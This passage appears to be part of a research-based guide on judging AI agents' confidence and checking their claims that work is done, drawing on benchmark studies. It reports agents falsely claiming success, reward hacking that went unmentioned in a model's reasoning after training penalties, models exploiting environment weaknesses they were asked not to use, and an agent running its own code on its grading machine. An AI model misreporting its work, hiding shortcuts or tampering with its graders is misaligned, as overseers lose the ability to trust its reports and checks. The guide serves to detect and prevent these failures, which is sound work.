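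Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of their agents five times, and in 42% of configurations the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Suppose half of a team's tasks have an 80% chance of success and the other half 20%. A forecaster who knew these chances exactly would still have an AUROC of only 0.80, because some of the easy tasks fail and some of the hard ones succeed. An AUROC of 0.64 is therefore closer to the best possible result than it looks, but it is still far too low to rely on when releasing code.

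### When to ask

By default, it is best to ask an agent for its estimate before it starts work. These early estimates ranked tasks at least as well as ordinary review did, and at that point a developer can still split the task, add information or do it by hand. Wiedmann and colleagues found that agents with more information about a task scored higher and predicted their scores more accurately, so a low estimate is a good reason to ask what information is missing.

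The evidence is weakest for asking during the work. Asking then can also interfere with the job if the same agent has to answer. Across Matsnev's five models and five sets of tasks, average success fell from 28.6% with one confidence question per step to 27.0% with two questions and a record of past answers. The drop is small and may partly be chance, but for GPT-5.1 on the website tasks, success fell from 32% to 19%. Asking a separate agent avoids this interference.

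Once an agent has finished its work, paying a model to look for bugs is a better use of money than simply asking it for a score, at least with models like Gemini and Claude. This does not replace testing the system itself, because the reviewer in the experiment could only read the code.

### How to phrase the question

A developer who asks an agent how likely it is to succeed should define success, for example by asking "How likely is it that every existing customer can log in after this change?" Someone can later check whether customers can log in, whereas "How likely is this to work?" leaves the agent to choose what counts as working. Once a patch is finished, the developer should ask for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail before asking for a probability.

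The reasons an agent gives are often more useful than its estimate. In the OpenLibrary case, the bug-hunting reviewer named the function at fault, which a developer could have confirmed in a minute. Checking a 25% estimate given without reasons would take many more runs. Kaddour and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers' stated reasons were correct, so a developer should check each one.

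It is worth asking an agent separately whether the request is clear enough, because it may be confident in its next step even when the user left out something important. Matsnev removed details from half of the household and shopping tasks and had the agents rate how complete each request was before acting. In the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, compared with 26% when it gave only a single confidence score. Of the requests it asked about, 94% were incomplete. In the shopping tasks, the extra question hardly helped, and GPT-5.1 still missed about nine in ten incomplete requests.

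Showing some models their past results can make them more cautious. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, and chose tasks so that a model would fail about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' choices were consistent with their stated estimates of success, and they lost money because those estimates were too high. The models that improved did so mainly by declining more work, and they became only slightly better at predicting which tasks they could do.

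### What to do with the answer

The evidence supports using an agent's estimates to decide what people review first. If a team can review only 20 of 100 patches, starting with the lowest estimates should catch more faults than picking at random, provided that the team's own records show an AUROC above 0.5. With 100 tasks, the interval around GPT's AUROC of 0.58 extended 0.12 either way, so it included 0.5, the score for guessing. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, it would take about 225 tasks for an AUROC of 0.58 to clearly exclude guessing.

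An estimate can also help choose between several attempts at the same task. Suvarna and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the records of 32 attempts by a small model and had it score each one. On the easier benchmark, the attempt it scored highest was correct 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect choice. Scores that are too high overall do no harm here, because the model only has to rank the attempts.

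Teams that run their own open models can also predict success from the model's internal activity instead of asking it. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three small coding models. The better of their two methods reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.84 across nine combinations of model and task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities of the words the model produced. The classifiers need labeled runs for training and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API generally don't provide.

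High scores do not justify releasing code without review. A team could make an exception for a narrow kind of task if, among several hundred recent tasks with scores above the cut-off, the failure rate was low enough given the consequences of a failure. The team would have to recheck the rate whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of tasks changed.

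## Checking an agent's claim that the work is done

An agent's report that the work is done is either true or false, unlike an estimate of success, and checking the system's state can show which. Developers objected to inaccurate self-reports in more than a fifth of the breakdowns in published coding sessions, but the session logs rarely record the state of the system afterward. Benchmarks are more useful for testing such reports because researchers can inspect the database after every run.

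### False successes in customer service

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. In a typical false success, the agent tells the customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it.

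The benchmark marks each run as passed or failed by comparing its outcome with the one the task specifies. Advani searched the agent's closing message in each of the 1,730 failed runs for phrases that were claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and for admissions or handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". A failed run with only claims counts as a false success, and one with only admissions or handovers counts as an honest failure. Runs with both kinds of phrase or neither count as ambiguous. Human readers checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

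| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

(The paper's text gives 48% for retail.) The last two columns are easy to confuse. Airline agents claimed success in almost half of their failed runs, but only about one in ten of all airline runs was a false success. The whole benchmark had 616 false successes in 9,876 runs.

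The same confusion can make one model look worse than another. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, a model that writes out long reasoning before acting. Advani read some of that reasoning and found arguments that an action should have worked, instead of checks that it had. But suppose one model fails 50 of 1,000 tasks and claims success in 79% of those failures, while another fails 400 and claims success in 13%. The first produces about 40 false successes and the second produces 52.

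The count of 616 is also approximate. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that an airline or retail run passes only if the agent leaves the database correct and tells the customer everything the task requires. An agent that changed a flight correctly but forgot to mention a fee would fail, and its true statement that it had changed the flight would count as a false success. The phrase lists may also have missed false successes among the 361 ambiguous runs. If all 361 were false successes, the total would rise from 6% to 10% of runs.

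Telecom differs from the other two domains because the simulated customer also has tools and can act on the shared system, a setup that *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) calls "dual-control". The customer can check the phone and report that it still has no signal before the agent closes the conversation. That may explain why only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes, and it suggests a simple safeguard for other work, which is to have someone other than the agent try the result before the conversation ends. Advani presents this explanation only as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only dual-control domain and differs from the others in other ways. Several of the search phrases also concern refunds, bookings and orders, so the lists may miss more false claims about phones.

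### Four readings of the AppWorld result

Advani's other benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld checks the final database against several hand-written statements, and a run passes only if all of them are true. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani did not need to interpret its wording. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had written "success".

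This is a selected group of runs by models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder). The models ran under four agent designs, but Advani dropped two of them because their agents never wrote "fail", whatever the result. Advani also dropped 1,042 runs under the other two designs because the agent stopped without writing any status. Readers can use the paper's counts to calculate the same 1,425 false successes as a share of other totals.

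| Out of | Runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a status | 1,879 | 75.8% |
| Runs in which the agent wrote "success" | 2,014 | 71% |
| Failed runs, counting those without a status as failures | 2,921 | 49% |
| All runs under the two designs | 3,510 | 41% |

The second row is the relevant one for a developer who has just read "success", because it gives the chance that the claim is false. The matching figure for tau2-bench is about 7%, assuming every successful run there also ended with a claim of success. Differences between the models probably explain much of the gap. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models released between 2023 and 2026 on the same office tasks and found that performance had "improved sharply", so 71% is a poor guide to current agents.

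One pattern in the AppWorld results may also hold for later models. False successes made up 88% of the failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. Agents presumably fail less often on easy tasks, but when they do, they are less likely to report it, which is a reason to check simple jobs too.

### Why LLM judges miss false claims

Many teams use an LLM to judge from the record of a run whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five models as judges on about 95 false successes and 105 true ones from tau2-bench. Their AUROC ranged from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.64. Instructions to review the run turn by turn or follow a checklist made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five, scored 0.58 on the full record and 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the full record and the benchmark's list of expected actions, it scored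 0.63.

A judge that does better without the closing message has probably been giving it too much weight. In another comparison that supports this, Advani had the judges score false successes and honest failures. Both are failures, so a perfect judge would score them similarly, giving an AUROC near 0.5. The actual AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, because the judges rated the false successes as more complete. For three of the judges, Advani also found that runs ending with confident wording scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome.

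AppWorld agents write no closing message, so the judges there saw only a list of the agent's calls to the applications. Advani concludes that the judges treated long and varied activity as a sign of completion, even when the agent had read data but changed nothing. Their best AUROC, 0.54, is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the sample contained only false successes and honest failures, and a judge that correctly rejected every run would also score about 0.5. Advani's text classifier reached 0.95 on the same kind of sample, but it was separating agents that had written "success" from agents that had written "fail", which the status field already records. Only the tau2-bench results show how well either method distinguishes false claims of success from true ones.

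How well a model judges an agent's work depends on both what it is shown and what it is told to do. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and made 300 faulty runs by inserting one known fault at a time into correct ones. Four kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A small open model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

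Even then, the judge rarely checked the reply against the steps the agent had taken. Mohammadi added an invented promise to 50 replies, for example that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught all eight examples of one wording, but only one of the other 42. The judge had a similar weakness when a model operated the desk itself. Thirteen of those 60 runs broke a rule or ended wrongly, and the judge flagged six. In all seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and replied as if the matter were settled.

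A judge that flags none of 100 good runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs are faulty and the judge flags 3.6% of good runs, nearly half of its flags are wrong.

### Letting the judge look at the system

A judge that reads only the record of a run can miss evidence the agent never looked up. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the final state of finished runs and let judges inspect it with tools. They scored the judges with F1, which is out of 100 and falls with both false alarms and misses. Access to the final state raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77.

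The gains were largest for presentations (25 to 31 points) and smallest for tasks in Postgres, a database (2 and 6 points). With access, GPT-5-mini scored 67 on the Postgres tasks, but a judge that always answered "success" would have scored about the same, since about half of those runs had succeeded. Access only helps if the judge looks in the right place, and more reasoning did not reliably help.

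A state check written as code looks in the same place every time. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared coded checks and an LLM judge with human reviewers on 120 runs of desktop tasks. The coded checks agreed with the humans on 113 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 95. The coded checks read the exact state of the application, while the judge had to infer it from parts of the record. Someone has to write the code for each kind of task, though, so teams with many kinds of task still look for a method that takes less work.

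### A classifier that counts words

Advani's faster alternative is a text classifier that has no access to the database. It turns the text of a run into a list of single words and word pairs and gives extra weight to those that appear in few runs. It learns which words and pairs are associated with false success from runs with known outcomes. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for an LLM judge.

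When Advani split the tau2-bench runs at random into training and test sets, the best version of the classifier had an AUROC of 0.94. The score was that high partly because the same tasks appeared in both sets, so the classifier could learn which tasks agents usually fail. On tasks that were not in the training set, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85.

The result could also be partly circular, because Advani used phrases such as "has been" to label the false successes and the classifier relies on some of the same phrases. Removing the classifier's 30 most important words and phrases lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and training it without the closing message still gave an AUROC of 0.92. These tests make it unlikely that the result is entirely circular, but Advani ran them on the random split, where the classifier could still recognize tasks from its training data.

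The classifier performs poorly on kinds of work it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not much better than the best judge. Adding 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain brought the simplest version back to 0.83, but a more complex version got worse. If one run in ten is a false success, a team has to check the state of about 1,000 runs to find 100 of them, so it needs a working state check before it can train the classifier.

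### What 100 checks would find

Suppose a team has 1,000 runs in which the agent appears to have finished, and 70 are false successes. The classifier ranks the runs by suspicion and people check those at the top. Advani's published rates give these results:

| Runs checked | False successes found | False successes missed | Checks spent on good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
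| 200 | 62 | 8 | 138 |

Checking 100 runs at random would find about seven false successes. Using the classifier to choose the 100 runs finds about seven times as many, but leaves 20 among the 900 runs that nobody opens. Another 100 checks would find only 12 of those.

Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. The two figures do not come from comparable samples. For any method, the share of false successes in its test sample equals

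flag rate × precision ÷ recall,

where precision is the share of flagged runs that are false successes and recall is the share of false successes that the method flags. For the classifier, this gives 0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge, it gives 0.10 × 0.58 ÷ 0.13, or about 45%. The judge's figure matches the sample of about 95 false and 105 true successes that Advani built for the judges. Flagging 10% of those 200 runs means flagging 20, so even a perfect judge could catch only 20 of the 95, or 21%. The classifier worked on a sample where a perfect method could have caught all of them.

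A fair comparison applies both methods to the same 1,000 runs. The judge's published results, adjusted to 7% false successes, suggest it would catch about 15% of them. Estimating from its AUROC of 0.64, and assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread, gives about 20%. Under the same assumption, the classifier's 72% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94, which is its result on the random split. On new tasks, where its AUROC is 0.83, it would catch only about 46%.

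| How the team chooses 100 of 1,000 runs | False successes found, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| At random | 7 |
| Best LLM judge (estimate) | 10–14 |
| Classifier, on new tasks in a familiar domain (estimate) | about 32 |
| Classifier, on tasks like those it trained on | about 50 |

The classifier still does better than the judges. Its AUROC of 0.83 is clearly higher than 0.64, and AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are. But on new tasks its advantage is about two or three times, compared with the four to eight times that Advani reports. The classifier was also trained on thousands of labeled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had none. None of the judges was a 2026 model, so newer ones may do better.

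### Scoring the report and the database together

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027; appeared November 2026) checks both the agent's report and the database. The benchmark has 420 Chinese-language requests from employees of an invented company, in areas such as finance, human resources and procurement. An LLM judge compares the recorded interaction with a written expected outcome. A program then carries out a known correct solution in a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's. A run passes only if both checks succeed.

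An agent that does nothing passes the database check on any task that only asks for information, so the check on its report is needed to catch it. The database check also catches an agent that describes a change it never made, which the check on its report can miss.

Across 124 combinations of model, harness and way of presenting the tools, pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. In the best combination, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, the report passed on 85.5% of tasks, and both the report and the database passed on 76.4%. The judge therefore accepted the report when the database was wrong on about 9% of tasks (38 of 420). Each combination attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few points between two combinations may be due to chance.

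The researchers also examined the database errors of another leading combination with the same model. In 60% of them, the agent wrote to the wrong record or entered a wrong value, and in 28% it never made the required change. A check that only confirms the agent changed something would miss most of these errors.

The hardest error to see involved a request to turn off an email auto-reply. The agent found the user's two mail accounts, chose the active one and called the right tool. But it set the auto-reply to the text "False" instead of the logical value false, which the program needed. The tool returned no error, and the auto-reply stayed on because many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true. The agent reported success and quoted the updated record as proof.

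A person who opened that record would also have seen "False". The judge agreed with human reviewers on 148 of 150 cases in an audit, but it missed this error because the record of the run looked correct. The database check caught the error because it compared the value's type as well as its appearance. Sending an email to the account and waiting for a reply would also have exposed it.

### A repair that lasts less than a second

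An agent's claim of success can be false even if its check was accurate when the agent made it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, gave agents broken but realistic applications to repair while simulated users kept sending requests. A separate stress test used a modified version of one task in which a process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent had to state whether it had resolved the fault.

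In 11 of 17 runs on a version of the task where the fault returned, the agent falsely reported that it had repaired the fault. In the other six, it correctly reported that the fault remained. On the ordinary version, it repaired the fault and correctly said so in all 17 runs. Before each false report, the agent had made a test write, which happened to succeed just before the fault returned. Telling the agent to verify its work would therefore not have been enough, because it also needed to check again later.

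Fu and colleagues designed the test to see whether their own checks would catch false reports, and the checks rejected all 11. They present the result as evidence about the checks, not the agents, and the figure of 11 in 17 does not estimate how often repairs fail in real systems.

The main benchmark, which includes 3,000 runs by ten models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, shows less artificial versions of the problem. In 1,638 runs, the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet 672 of these still failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the service had not recovered. For example, a queue was still draining, or the original fault had left duplicate records. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs. They declared the work complete in 549 of these runs, and only 15 of the 595 passed.

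Waiting longer before reporting did not by itself help the agents. Those that made no further changes after a full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Some undid their own repairs, for example by raising a limit beyond its safe maximum. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, but the result is still a good reason to have a separate program with read-only access do the later checks.

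### How to design a state check

The procedure below combines the methods that worked in these benchmarks. Its examples come from the online shop whose agent repaired the login page but locked out customers with old accounts.

1. **Write down the expected end state before the agent starts.** *WorkBench* (2024) did this by fixing one correct final state of its databases for every task. "Login works" is too vague to test. "A customer from each year since the shop opened can log in with an existing password" is specific, and writing it would have reminded the developer that the test copy had no old accounts. The check should fail on the broken system and pass on a known good repair. Fu and colleagues run both tests on every task, because a check that passes when the agent does nothing is worthless.

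2. **Read the result by a separate route.** The agent's message and the reply from its own tool are not independent evidence, as the auto-reply case shows. A separate program with read-only access should query the database, compare exact values and types, and then try the function as a user would. At the shop, it would log in through the public page. The agent should have no access to this program. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 found a way to run its own code on the machine that graded it.

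3. **Repeat the check after a delay.** Fu and colleagues keep traffic running for three minutes after the agent finishes, and they restart the affected service or trigger the fault again. Three minutes is right for their faults but not for every system. The delay should be longer than the slowest process that could undo the work. If the shop copies customer records from an old system every night, the developer should check login again the next morning.

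4. **Look for unwanted changes.** List what the agent may change, take a copy of the relevant data and settings before the run, and investigate every other difference afterward. At the shop, the number of accounts should stay the same, and no password should change unless its owner reset it. Some side effects are visible only in data that the agent never opened. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a presentation to the right email group. The message looks like routine internal mail until someone queries the group's membership and finds an outside address.

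5. **Check required steps in the log.** An agent can issue the correct refund without first confirming that the customer is entitled to it, and the final database will look the same either way. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found such procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes on an earlier version of tau2-bench. A simple rule can search the log for the missing step.

6. **Record the agent's claim next to the result.** This gives the team its own count of false successes, honest failures and total runs for each kind of task. If it cannot check every run, it should choose some at random and others by suspicion. Only the random ones can show how often the agent's claims are false, because a classifier that works well fills the other group with failures. In the example of 1,000 runs, half of the 100 most suspicious were false successes, although the rate for all of them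 was 7%.

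## Finding out why the model gave no warning

A state check can show that an agent's report of success was false, but not why the agent gave no warning. The cause may be how developers grade models, feedback that covers only part of the task, training that discourages a model from mentioning problems, or missing information. Several of these can affect the same run. The record of the run usually narrows the possible causes without showing which ones applied, so an investigator often has to rerun the task with one thing changed.

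### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. Developers try to raise benchmark scores, and guessing raises them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the project's tests or fails.

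A second paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

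The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let *t* be the confidence above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

This is zero when *p* equals *t* and positive when *p* is higher. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points.

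| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score once confidence passed about 67%.

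GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in the experiment on agents' confidence. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong patch, an agent with that success rate would average −1.6 points per task if it submitted every patch, and 0 if it submitted nothing.

The argument explains why an agent submits a doubtful patch better than it explains why the agent's report leaves out the doubt. SWE-bench tests only the patch, so an agent that adds "I have not tested old accounts" to its closing message gets the same score as one that doesn't. This kind of grading discourages an agent from giving up or stopping to ask a question, but it doesn't discourage caveats, so their absence needs a further explanation.

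### What happens when wrong answers cost points

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they didn't. The paper gives scores with no penalty for wrong answers and with a one-point penalty, so the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

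| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A developer who compared only the share of right answers would reject the safeguard for all four models, although it cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two-thirds. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, versions of the safeguard improved every model's score at each penalty level.

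Even without the safeguard, the models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Incentives are therefore only part of the problem. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right will answer under a penalty of 3 even if its real chance is 60%. Telling a coding agent that false reports of success carry a heavy penalty may help, but it won't correct overconfidence.

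A test on a smaller model suggests that models don't always guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B without telling it how confident it should be before answering. Gemma was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was 38.6%. A model that always guessed would answer at any confidence, so Gemma behaved as if a wrong answer carried a penalty of about 0.63 points. When given a confidence threshold, Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight. A rise of one percentage point in its confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 percentage points in the threshold. This made Gemma somewhat too cautious, whereas the four larger models answered too readily.

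*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some wrong answers are not guesses. Models also repeat common human misconceptions, and may do so confidently. A coding agent could be confident that a library function works as most tutorials describe, when the project uses an older version that works differently. A penalty would not stop that error, because the agent would have no uncertainty to report.

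The guessing explanation fits best when the record of a run shows that the agent wrote down a doubt, did nothing to resolve it and submitted the work anyway. An investigator can test this by repeating the run with an added instruction such as "If you can't confirm that every existing customer can log in, say so, and I will count that as an acceptable result." If the agent now stops or warns, it could already detect the problem, but the original instructions gave it too little reason to mention it.

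### Feedback that covers only part of the task

An agent may also report success because everything it could easily measure went well. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) built a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. They tested a coding agent, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 20 tasks that ranged from easy to very hard. In one sample task, a customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent has to allocate stock, order more chairs to be made, and keep a gross margin of at least 25%. A separate program then compared the company's database with the correct end state.

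With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, but it did not satisfy the constraints on the hardest ones. It "almost always reported success", whether its solution was good or bad.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that uneven feedback is the reason. Odoo returns an error when a script uses a wrong field name or sends a malformed request, but it accepts a purchase that breaks company policy. In one task, the agent was allowed to order only from American vendors. The vendor records had a country field, but the agent wrote code that selected vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, and the code ran without an error. Models that learn to program get clear signals when code fails, so they may learn to treat a task as complete once the code runs. That works reasonably well in programming, where tests cover much of what the developer wants,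 but badly in business tasks, where they don't.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The paper gives no count of false reports, and both models date from 2025. A direct test would be to make Odoo reject any order from a foreign vendor and check whether the agent then corrected its code or reported the problem. If it did neither, the lack of an error message would not be the main cause.

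Another of their cases shows why more feedback might not be enough. The agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge and searched the database for a fridge location that didn't exist. The search found nothing, and the agent concluded that someone had already discarded the boards, but they were in the warehouse with the others. The empty result was feedback about the business task, but the agent interpreted it to fit its assumption.

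To check whether uneven feedback was the cause, an investigator can list every test, error message and query result in the run and note which part of the request each one covers. At the online shop, the passing tests covered password checks for new accounts, but nothing covered accounts from before 2019. If nothing on the list covers the part that failed, uneven feedback is a good explanation. If something does cover it and the agent misread it, as with the circuit boards, a new test may not help.

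### Training that discourages admissions

Human preferences can teach a model to leave out a caveat even when a benchmark would not penalize it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings to score answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn to favor them too. An agent that adds "I could not test this" might therefore score lower than one that says "Everything works" if the rater sees only the two reports. That would explain why a final report lacks a caveat, but the evidence is about answers in general, not reports by coding agents.

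Google has described a case in which training made a model less open about what it was doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The details are in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analyzed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

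| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working, even though the solutions showed more signs of hacking than before. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then 100 hacks, 11 of them silent, would have become 126, 46 of them silent. The number of openly mentioned hacks would then have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is in wording, so the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed may have fallen much less.

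Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to visible reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It is weaker evidence about ordinary coding agents, because the result comes from one small run and concerns shortcuts that look deliberate, whereas an agent that doesn't know about an old password format isn't hiding a shortcut.

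A model's reasoning can also stop matching its actions even when training doesn't directly penalize what it writes. A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) told open models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit them anyway during training. The written reasoning did not match the model's actions in a run that penalized drifting too far from the original model, but it did in a run without that penalty. The team calls the investigation preliminary, and the difference between the two runs could have other causes.

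A note that describes a problem is good evidence that the agent had found it, but a missing note proves little, since more than a third of the hacks at the end of Google's run had none. The agent's actions matter more, so an investigator should look for a deleted test, an expected value written directly into the code, or a command that suppresses an error message, and then check whether the notes or the final report explain it.

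Teams can create the same pressure with their own rules. If a company penalizes every agent report that admits to skipping a test, the agent's developers may tune it until the admissions disappear. Only a separate record of which tests ran can show whether the agent stopped skipping tests or just stopped reporting the skips.

### Missing information and vague instructions

People who defend the agent often say that the developer should have given it better instructions, and sometimes they are right. A model can't name a specific dependency that it has never seen and can't look up. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their account. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake, so a model with a better incentive to admit doubt might still give no warning.

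A model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before further training. A company's private decision in 2019 to change its password format is similarly hard to infer. It may not be in the training data at all, so the agent has to find it in the code, the documentation or the live system.

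The case for blaming the surrounding system is strongest when a person or another program had a fact the agent needed but could not access. Supplying that fact helps every agent that does the job, whichever model it uses.

Missing information only partly explains why an agent gives no warning. An agent that can't see production data can still report that it can't. Even without knowing about the older password format, it could have told the developer that it tested only new accounts, which might have prompted the developer to think of the older customers. Agents can also fail to use information they have. In the Odoo study, the agent started with examples of only five data models and no full documentation, which probably caused some of its errors. But in a task about vacation requests, the prompt specified that days off should be consecutive, and the agent split them up and claimed success.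 In some purchasing tasks, it retrieved the rules on margins and delivery times correctly but did not apply them. A longer specification would not have supplied anything new in those cases. Constraint violations were also the most common type of breakdown in published coding sessions.

It therefore helps to establish where the missing fact was during the run.

| Where the fact was | Example at the shop | Most useful change |
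|---|---|---|
| Nowhere the agent could look | Old accounts existed only in production | Add an old account to the test copy |
| In a file the agent didn't open | A script described the 2019 change | Require a search for earlier changes before editing |
| In text the agent had read | The developer had mentioned older customers | Check that requirement separately before release |

Hindsight makes instructions look vaguer than they were. Once you know about the failure, "fix the login error" seems to be missing a sentence about old accounts. A fairer test is to show the original request and the same files to a colleague who hasn't heard about the incident, and ask what could go wrong. If the colleague quickly asks about older accounts, the agent could have asked too. If several colleagues miss the problem, the instructions or the test copy are more likely to be at fault.

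The investigator can also run the task several times with and without the missing fact, because agents vary from run to run. If the agent handles or reports the problem in 2 of 10 runs without the fact and in 8 of 10 with it, chance is an unlikely explanation (*p* ≈ 0.02). A change from 4 to 7 would be much less convincing, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. If the agent still gives no warning when it has the fact, missing information wasn't the main cause.

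### Error or deception

Before calling a false report of success deceptive, an investigator should have evidence that contrary information was already in the record when the agent wrote the report, and that the agent had interpreted it correctly. An error message can establish only the first point, because the agent may have overlooked the message or blamed it on something harmless.

| Before the report of success | In the agent's notes | Most likely reading |
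|---|---|---|
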